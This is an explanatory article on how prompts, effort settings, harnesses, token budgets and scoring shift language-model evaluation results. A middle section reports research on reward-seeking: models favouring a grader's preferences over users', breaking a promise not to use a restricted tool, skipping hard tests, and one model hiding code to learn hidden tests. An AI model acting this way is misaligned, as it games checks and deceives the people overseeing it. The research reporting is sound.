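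The stopping rule covers two faults with different causes. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task early by listing what remains, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop to ask a question. OpenAI attributes this to the model's design as a collaborator, which makes it ask where earlier models would have made an assumption. Telling either model to persist can make it more likely to try approaches the user wouldn't like, so a rule against stopping should appear alongside the permissions.

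The report lets a person check the work without repeating it. OpenAI suggests a similar request for finding faults in the instructions themselves. If something in a file makes the model pause, it should name the file and quote the line. A user can check a quoted line more easily than a model's general explanation of its own behaviour.

Most jobs don't need all of this. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to show the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, since anything that confuses them will probably confuse the model. The difference between the two library prompts can't be credited to format alone, because the longer one also contains facts that the shorter one lacks and goes to a model with tools. A proper test would put the same facts into an ordinary paragraph and check whether adding the headings improves the results.

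### Effort levels

Users once asked for more reasoning in words. Developers of recent models provide a setting, usually called effort, that controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic gives this advice for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Effort | Recommended use | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Quick exchanges, well-specified tasks, high volumes | Scores close to Claude Fable 5.1's at higher levels |
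| Medium | Interactive coding, chat, everyday work | More early stopping than at higher levels, as with low |
| High (default) | Hard coding, research, long unattended runs | Better than medium on most coding and knowledge-work tests |
| Extra high | The hardest long tasks, if the user has measured a gain | Slightly higher coding scores for many more tokens |
| Max | Measuring the model's ceiling, or rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter | Slow, with many more tokens than extra high |

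The effort setting can override the prompt. At medium effort and above, the model still thought first when Anthropic told it to answer directly without deliberating. But effort barely changes how long the replies are, so a user who wants shorter ones has to ask for them in the prompt.

What a capability test measures depends on the effort level. A score at the default describes roughly what a user gets, while a score at max is closer to what the model can do. Even at max, the model might do better with different tools or instructions, and Anthropic found that going above high helps more on some tasks than on others. Changing the level also affects both the number of tool calls and the amount of thinking.

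Levels with the same name don't match across models. Anthropic warns that the amount of thinking at a given level can differ even between its own models, and tells users to rerun their tests instead of carrying a setting over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same five level names, from low to max, but the two companies' models may use very different amounts of computing at "high". A tester who wants a fair comparison should report tokens, time or cost along with the level.

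When reasoning is on, OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept temperature or top-p settings and don't return token probabilities, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. A tester can still sample several answers for pass@k, but can't tune the sampling as with a base model or use token probabilities to gauge the model's confidence.

### Advice that expires

If the right prompt depends on how a model was trained, guidance should change when the model does, and in 2026 it changed quickly. *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides for different Claude models. Anthropic advises readers to treat a technique named for one model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

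Advice for one model can be the opposite of advice for another. Anthropic has a section for users whose Fable 5.2 sessions start more subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) than the work needs. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than users want, and provides text that encourages it to delegate. Using that text in a Claude harness might make excessive delegation worse.

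The same can happen between versions of one model. GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, formatted replies, so a developer might have added "be concise" to its instructions. By November, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) had reported that the newer version writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting such instructions. If the developer keeps "be concise", the newer model's replies could be too terse.

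OpenAI's general approach to prompting has also changed. *OpenAI가 공개한 GPT-6 Astra 공식 활용 가이드* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, compares the company's successive guides. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly advised clearing out long system prompts and starting with as little as possible. For Astra, it lists the model's tendencies and offers text for steering each one.

Old instructions do more damage when a model follows instructions closely. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions and also more sensitive to anything in its context. Agents often load "skills", which are files of reusable instructions, and AGENTS.md, a standing file of project rules. An unclear or conflicting line in one of these files can make Astra pause early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing them. *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* also warns against letting them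 bloat the context. Anthropic similarly tells users to review prompts, skills and harnesses written for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. A stray sentence can still change what an agent does, mostly through the instruction it contains.

This guidance rests largely on the companies' own tests, for which they often publish no numbers. OpenAI offers a dozen or so pieces of suggested text for GPT-6 but doesn't give scores for the same tasks with and without them. Anthropic reports the direction of its effort results but not their size. Readers therefore can't tell how often a suggestion fixes a problem, or on which tasks.

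The guides are still better evidence than most reports from individual users. The developers run far more tests than any one user, and a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The guides are therefore fairly strong evidence that the tendencies exist, but weaker evidence that the suggested text corrects them.

### Why a model may suit the harness it was trained in

A tool call is text that the model writes in a format the harness can read. One harness might have an agent edit a file by giving the exact words to replace, and another might require a patch that marks added and deleted lines. A model that made millions of edits of one kind in training will probably make that kind more reliably than the other, for the same reason that the base models in earlier experiments did better with familiar layouts.

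Over a long task, even a small difference in the share of valid calls matters. A model has a 74% chance of making 60 calls without a mistake if 99.5% of its calls are valid, but only a 30% chance if 98% are. A malformed call needn't end the task, because a good harness returns an error message and lets the model try again. But each failed call uses up time and context, which can lower the score under a fixed budget.

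Besides using different formats, harnesses differ in how they shorten a long history, how much of a command's output they show and when they end a session. An agent can learn habits that depend on any of these. For example, if its training harness always warned it before its context ran out, it might never learn to save its notes early.

A mismatch between the test setup and a model's API can look the same in a score as a mismatch with its training. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also call them through the older one, Chat Completions, but only with reasoning switched off. An evaluator who kept every model on the older interface for fairness would test Sol and Luna without reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.2, a request can fail if the harness edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's previous thinking.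 Harnesses that trim or rewrite old messages to save space would need changes before they could test this model.

There is little evidence that training makes a model work better in the harness it was trained with. The K2 Team's final round of tuning for unfamiliar harness formats comes closest, but that is a developer's account of one model, and the extra tuning may have taught the model more than formats. On the other side, OpenAI quotes Silas Alberti of Cognition, whose company put GPT-6 Astra into the harness of its coding agent, Devin, on launch day and saw the best results yet on an internal benchmark. That suggests a strong model can do well in another company's harness, but the testimonial gives no figures and doesn't show whether the model would have done better in OpenAI's.

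A convincing test would run each model in each harness. With models A and B, each in its own developer's harness and in the other's, the home advantage is

$$(s_{A,\text{home}} - s_{A,\text{away}}) + (s_{B,\text{home}} - s_{B,\text{away}})$$

Suppose model A scores 70% in its own harness and 60% in B's, while model B scores 66% in its own harness and 62% in A's. The models score 10 and 4 points higher in their own harnesses, an average of 7. If the only difference were that A's harness was better for both models by the same amount, A's gain from using its own harness would equal B's loss, and the average would be zero. Testing one model in both harnesses can't show whether it scores higher in its own because that harness is better or because the model is suited to it.

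### What a model believes about its grader

A model trained against many graders may read success criteria not only as a description of what the user wants but also as information about how it will be scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a late training checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 line for a random odd number. The prompt also contained metadata, apparently there by accident, about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

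The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes transcripts in which models responded quite differently to a stated grader preference. One model took it for a trap and did the opposite. Another sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples don't show how common such responses are.

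Because models can be so suspicious of a prompt, Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs by further training instead. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, then

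$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and write comprehensions to please them.

The tests covered several checkpoints from an o3 capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

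A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then turned out to need the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

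In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Before the extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards completion. So most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model break its promise far less often. Such honesty may last only as long as the model thinks someone is grading it.

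The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please one known party, and it identified the right party on a set of short Python tasks. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour. The gap was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests.

These results are limited evidence about prompts. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The beliefs came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much a line such as "hidden tests will score your work" in a prompt would change an agent's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, mostly coding, where developers train models heavily and tests are a visible part of the work. Many capability evaluations of agents share those features.

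#### Why varied training might make it stronger

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

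A simple calculation shows how training in many environments can favor a general strategy. Suppose each environment has its own trick for getting the reward, and one general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in all of them. Each episode multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in it by 1.01, and each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. After 1,000 episodes in a single environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 1,000 episodes are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick works in only 100 of them and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy works in all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which leaves it with nearly eight times the weight of any trick.

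The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments and always works as well as the trick. It also leaves out another general strategy, doing what the user asked. When the grader rewards exactly that, training doesn't favor either general strategy. The trend in o3 fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because we can't separate the effect of the training's variety from the effect of its length in a single run.

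Training on many formats should make a model depend less on the wording of a prompt, but if the prediction is right, it may also make the model focus more on whoever is scoring it.

### Completing the task and passing its check

An agent could pass the library's tests by returning the expected fine for the dates that appear in them, while borrowers would still pay too much on any other date. This is reward hacking, and a model can do it without reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may do honest work because it expects the grader to reward that. Released models do cheat. The same researchers report that the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

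Checks can be wrong in both directions, so the pass rate and the rate of completed tasks can differ:

$$P(\text{complete}) = P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{complete} \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{complete} \mid \text{fail})$$

Suppose an agent passes its tests in 80% of runs, and it has actually completed the task in 85% of those passes. A quarter of the failures are correct work that the tests rejected. The agent then completes 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 73%, of its tasks. Now suppose the tester adds a detailed description of the tests to the prompt. The pass rate rises to 90%, but the agent has completed the task in only 75% of passes, and the tests no longer reject any correct work. The agent now completes 67.5% of its tasks, 5.5 points fewer than before, even though its pass rate rose by 10 points.

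It is safer to describe the wanted result fully and hide some of the checks from the agent than to leave out the success criteria, because an agent that doesn't know what the user wants will fail for that reason. For the library, one hidden check could recalculate the fines for several past Octobers after the agent has finished, using loans that were never in its folder.

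## How far do scores move when only the elicitation changes?

Describing the tests in a prompt can raise an agent's pass rate without making the agent any better. Prompt layout, a request for reasoning, a different harness or a larger token budget can also change a model's score. A change that raised every model's score by the same amount would not affect comparisons between models, but rankings can change when the same choice helps one model and hurts another.

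Here is an invented example with two models and two prompts:

| | With solved examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 62 | 55 |
| Reasoning model | 58 | 71 |

The chat model leads by 4 points when the prompt includes examples, but the reasoning model leads by 16 when it doesn't. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish accurate results with different winners. Adding examples raises the chat model's score by 7 points and lowers the reasoning model's by 13, so the choice of prompt style moves the gap by 20 points. Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score in a similar way. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, the reasoning model leads by 9.

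### One character between examples

A few-shot prompt needs something to separate one example from the next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a question mark, and changed nothing else. These are the best and worst scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test:

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference in points |
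|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 46 |

(The full results contain a slightly lower score for Qwen, 40.1% with a dollar sign.)

Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so someone who happened to use a question mark as the separator might conclude that Gemma and GPT-4o know very little. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance could explain a gap of perhaps 2 points between the best and worst of 30 separators, but not one of 16 or more.

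The table shows extremes, though, and most separators did much better than the worst one. For GPT-4o, 28 of the 30 separators gave scores between 61% and 79%, and the colon and the question mark did worse. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores for three of the four open models varied by less than 6 points. On CommonsenseQA, the variation ranged from 5 points for Qwen to 40 for the larger Llama, which varied more than the smaller one.

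Su and colleagues conclude that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but their MMLU results support a weaker claim. If the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. The small Llama leads only if the models get different separators, such as a line break for Llama and a hash sign for the others. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beats all three with every separator. So format can reverse the order of models with similar scores, but on this test it didn't hide a large difference in ability.

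Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the small Llama's on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. So part of the problem was probably that the models couldn't tell where one example ended. Training data may explain why a line break usually works well, since it was by far the most common of the separators that Su and colleagues counted in an open instruction-tuning dataset, but it doesn't explain why an exclamation mark worked about as well.

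Changing the separator doesn't always move scores much. After Su and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, its MMLU score stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% with all 30 separators. They don't report how much the score varied before tuning, so we can't tell whether the tuning made it stable.

### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring. When software scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

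Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template, then measured how well the rankings from every pair of templates agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order never changed. These are the averages for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Scored by option probabilities | Scored by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
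| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the models' order still changed often. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, but that may only be because they are easy to tell apart from the small open ones.

For each of six benchmarks, Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The template changed the result at least once on the other 27%, and on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Such gains and losses can cancel out in a model's average, as with Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K.

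The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring and the elicitation, because the model has to favour an option immediately in one condition and writes an answer in the other. The comparison on the MATH benchmark better isolates the effect of scoring, since both methods score written solutions. There, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave the same rank correlation as the judge model, 0.96. So stable results don't require a judge model, as long as the program can recognise a correct answer in different forms.

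Rigid scoring probably accounts for much of what Su and colleagues found in the open models, which they appear to have scored by probabilities. Its effect is less clear for GPT-4o, which had to write its answers because its interface didn't provide probabilities. The usual program for extracting answers failed on GPT-4o's replies, so Su and colleagues wrote their own. If that program also missed some correct answers after a question mark, the 46-point difference is partly a scoring error. Having a judge mark the same replies would show whether it is.

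Hua and colleagues didn't run the same tests on older models, so they can't show how much of recent models' apparent robustness comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

Grading is even harder in alignment tests, where there may be no correct answer. A small five-day project in mid-2026 gave 14 models reworded versions of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The 26 variations changed things like formatting, typos and tone, and judge models scored the replies. The results were noisy. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and large changes of tone did not have consistently larger effects than small changes of format. On the sycophancy test, though, rewording a prompt usually changed a model's score more than repeating the original prompt did.

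The most consistent result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. The project tested dozens of combinations of test and variation, so this result could be due to chance. A few old Llama models also accounted for most of the link with capability, and the project used only seven original prompts. Its results are a reason to repeat alignment tests with different wording, but they don't reliably show how far scores move.

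### Asking for reasoning changes more than polishing the prompt

HELM, a set of benchmarks and public leaderboards from Stanford, usually gives every model the same prompt on a given test. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's prompts with ones built by DSPy, a program that lays out prompts and can search for better ones. The comparison covered four models on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions. The table shows average accuracy.

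| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| DSPy layout, no request for reasoning | 65.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| DSPy layout, reasoning requested | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| The same, with examples found by search | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 73.1% |
| The same, with instructions and examples found by search | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 73.1% |

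Asking for reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement in the first three models. The searches added almost nothing more, though they made each prompt about 1,500 tokens longer. For a test of medical calculations, one search produced an instruction to act as an expert in a busy emergency room, where a patient's life may depend on the model's accuracy. On that test, the prompts from this search scored within a point of the plain request for reasoning for all four models.

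o3 Mini reasons without being told to, and asking it to reason didn't help. It did gain about 2 points from the new layout. On GPQA, the new layout alone raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%. So a model that doesn't need instructions about how to think may still be sensitive to how a tester presents the question and collects the answer.

Aali and colleagues then compared each model's score under HELM's prompt with its best score under any prompt, and found that the order of two models changed on three of the seven benchmarks:

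| Benchmark | Fixed prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | o3 Mini 77.1%, Claude 76.3% | Claude 80.6%, o3 Mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 84.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini 34.0%, Claude 21.0% | Claude 35.3%, o3 Mini 34.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 2 to 3 points either side of each score, so the new leader is clearly ahead only on GSM8K. On MedCalc-Bench, the two models score about the same with their best prompts, so the important change is that a 13-point gap disappeared. Claude was apparently much worse than o3 Mini at medical calculations only when it didn't write out the steps. That is perhaps less useful to know than a general weakness would be, since a user can easily ask for the steps.

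Better prompts don't always bring models closer together. On GPQA, the difference between o3 Mini and Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

### Developers' harnesses against general ones

An agent's harness controls far more than a separator does. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether models do clearly better in their developer's own harness, as one would expect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half of the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 in Triframe, where an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and others choose among them. METR then repeated the measurements in Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had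 optimised for their own models.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own harnesses. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex in only 14.5%, which favors METR's Triframe harness but could easily be chance.

The transcripts suggest why a carefully engineered harness might not help: one that works well with a person present may lose much of its advantage in an automated test. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered a nonexistent user further help, such as committing its changes to a code repository. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, recognised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex and can correct such behaviour,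 but METR's tests run without them.

METR also found preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, using one harness for both models would favour one of them, as in the invented example. METR gives no figures for this, and its main comparison covers only two models from 2025. That comparison is fair evidence that switching to a developer's harness doesn't change results dramatically on these tasks, but it can't rule out smaller differences, or larger ones for models that have had more training in a particular harness. METR thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might benefit more from Codex.

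METR found another scoring problem while checking the harness. It looked for tasks where the developers' harnesses did far worse than its own, and discovered that the scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Without this check, METR would have attributed some scoring errors to the harness.

### The computing budget

The largest recent effects come from how long testers let an agent work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with far more tokens than usual. When an agent's history grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. Each agent had five attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The researchers also included results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks that covered other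 models as well.

More tokens helped on most of the benchmarks, but not on all of them:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Result beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | Kept improving |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | Kept improving |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | Levelled off |

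AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. It suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An agent that writes medical advice has no similar way to find its mistakes. (The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.)

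The effect on time horizon is even larger. AISI defines time horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best current models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. These figures are approximate because AISI estimated them by fitting a curve to success rates, but fitting error could not plausibly explain a sevenfold difference.

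A small token budget lowers scores most on longer tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, is an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

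A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which means they doubled in about five-eighths of the time. Newer models make better use of long runs, so a fixed budget understates their ability more than it does for older models. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

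This complicates the claim that newer models are less sensitive to elicitation. Models that reason by default gain less from better prompts, as o3 Mini did, but newer models gain more from a larger budget. Newer models may now be less sensitive to the wording of the prompt and more sensitive to how much work the tester allows.

Some of the measured gains depend on a grader that users may not have. In one version of McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a grader told the agent whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first success. With hundreds of submissions, this resembles pass@k with a perfect checker. In the other version, the agent saw only a message that its answer had been saved. They found that repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, and that feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. The cybersecurity runs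 all included feedback, which is fairly realistic because attackers usually know when they have gotten into a system. A researcher working on an open problem has nobody to confirm that an answer is right.

When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but METR started with more than three times AISI's smaller budget, used different tasks and didn't let the agent keep submitting answers until one was right. A larger budget helps only if the agent was running out of tokens on tasks it could otherwise finish. Since quadrupling the budget made little difference, METR could be fairly confident that a shortage of tokens wasn't limiting the agent.

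### Can do it once, or does it every time

Large budgets and repeated submissions, like pass@k with many samples, show what a model can achieve at its best. Reliability needs a stricter measure, the chance that all $k$ answers are correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, this is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, four attempts give a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass⁴ of 65.6%. Pass@4 measures the model's ceiling and pass⁴ measures its reliability. The gap between the two scores widens as the number of attempts, $k$, increases, even though the model hasn't changed.

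*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their ceiling, which counts a success on any of the repeated tries, was 100%. When a model had to be right every time on all four versions of a question, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

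A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time would get all 16 answers right (four tries at each of four versions) in only 61% of families. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster, with repeated mistakes on a few families and none on most. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped less there than on text. Errors are easier for users to manage when they occur in predictable places.

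The models had almost the same ceiling, but the difference between ceiling and reliability ranged from 7.6 points for the steadiest model to 80.1 for the least steady.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would surprise people, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The test also combines variation from sampling the same question repeatedly with variation from changing the question. But it shows why a high single-try score can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in an automated process where one error spoils the result.

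### When the best prompt is only the luckiest

Some of the variation in scores between prompts is luck, so trying several prompts and reporting only the best score tends to overstate how well the model performs.

Take another invented example. A tester tries ten prompts on 200 questions, and all ten are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. Here "true" means the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error of each score is

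$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points. The scores will therefore scatter around 60%, with some near 57% and others near 63%. If the errors were independent, the highest of ten scores would on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 5 points. The tester would report 65% for a prompt that is no better than the rest. With 100 prompts the expected bonus would be nearly 9 points.

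In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the prompts face the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores will be too high together, and choosing among them can't add to that part of the error. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of any two prompts, the bonus from picking the best of ten is roughly

$$1.54 \times 3.5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from about 5 points to 2.7. That is still enough to reverse a close ranking, particularly if the tester tries ten prompts on a favourite model and only one on its rival.

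The tester can remove this bonus by choosing the prompt on a separate selection set and reporting its score only on questions that played no part in the choice. In the invented example, the winning prompt would average 60% on the new questions, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. A prompt that really is better would keep its advantage. Splitting the 200 questions in half makes the final score less precise, since it leaves only 100 questions and raises the standard error to 4.9 points. But that error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

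The bias can easily return even when search programs choose prompts on separate validation questions, as they did in Aali and colleagues' study. There, each model's "best prompt" score is its highest result among five prompting methods on the test itself. On MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 questions, taking the best of five equally good methods would add about 1.5 points if their errors were independent, and less if the methods shared questions. This inflates every model's score to some extent, so much of the effect cancels when comparing models, but it slightly exaggerates how far the fixed prompt falls below a model's best. The study's average gain of 4 points from structured prompts avoids the problem because it uses the mean of the three methods that prompt for reasoning rather than the highest.

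## How should capability evaluators choose their methods?

Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks when a tester asks plainly, 45% in its developer's recommended harness, and 60% after training on similar tasks. All three scores can be accurate, and which one to report depends on the question. The 30% score describes what an ordinary user gets. A fair comparison with a rival model requires preparing both equally well. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of the tasks, the evaluator should report 60%, because stopping at 45% would wrongly suggest that the model falls below the threshold.

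Under-elicitation does the most harm when an evaluation is meant to set an upper bound on dangerous ability. In a comparison, the error partly cancels out if it lowers both scores, but nothing offsets it in an upper bound. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards, and nothing about the result will look wrong. Overestimates also cause problems, such as delays and needless restrictions, but those are easier to reverse than a release.

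The error can be large. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

### Five options

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt for every model | Typical use, if users write similar prompts | Very little | Favours models trained on similar prompts |
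| Each developer's recommended setup | Typical use of finished products | Several harnesses to run and check | Mixes the quality of the model with that of its setup |
| Best of several prompt styles | Comparisons, first estimates of an upper bound | One full set of runs per style | Rewards luck, unless the evaluator picks the style on separate questions |
| Automatic prompt search | Upper bounds where training is impossible | Many runs and usually an answer key | Often adds little to a plain request for reasoning |
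| Fine-tuning on the task | Upper bounds, comparisons of potential | Training access and suitable data | May teach the ability it is meant to reveal |

When evaluators want an upper bound on a model's capability, it makes sense to try the methods that take the least effort first. As Gwern's maxim implies, a real success is enough to show that the model has the capability, so if a plain prompt already takes it past the threshold, evaluators can skip the other runs. They need the more demanding methods only when scores are low.

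UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's AI evaluation institute for testers with few resources. The institute recommends that they first work out which results would change a decision, then run light tests and go deeper where they find a signal. This is sensible for most purposes but risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because under-elicitation can make a light test miss an ability the model has.

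Using each developer's own setup may not solve the problem, since METR found no significant advantage for developers' harnesses in its tests. Developers also have a reason to tune their models and setups to well-known tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game between its designer and the developers, and finds that ordinary scoring can leave developers endlessly chasing small gains. It then studies a rule under which the designer gives all models the same tuning before ranking them.

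### The same training for every model

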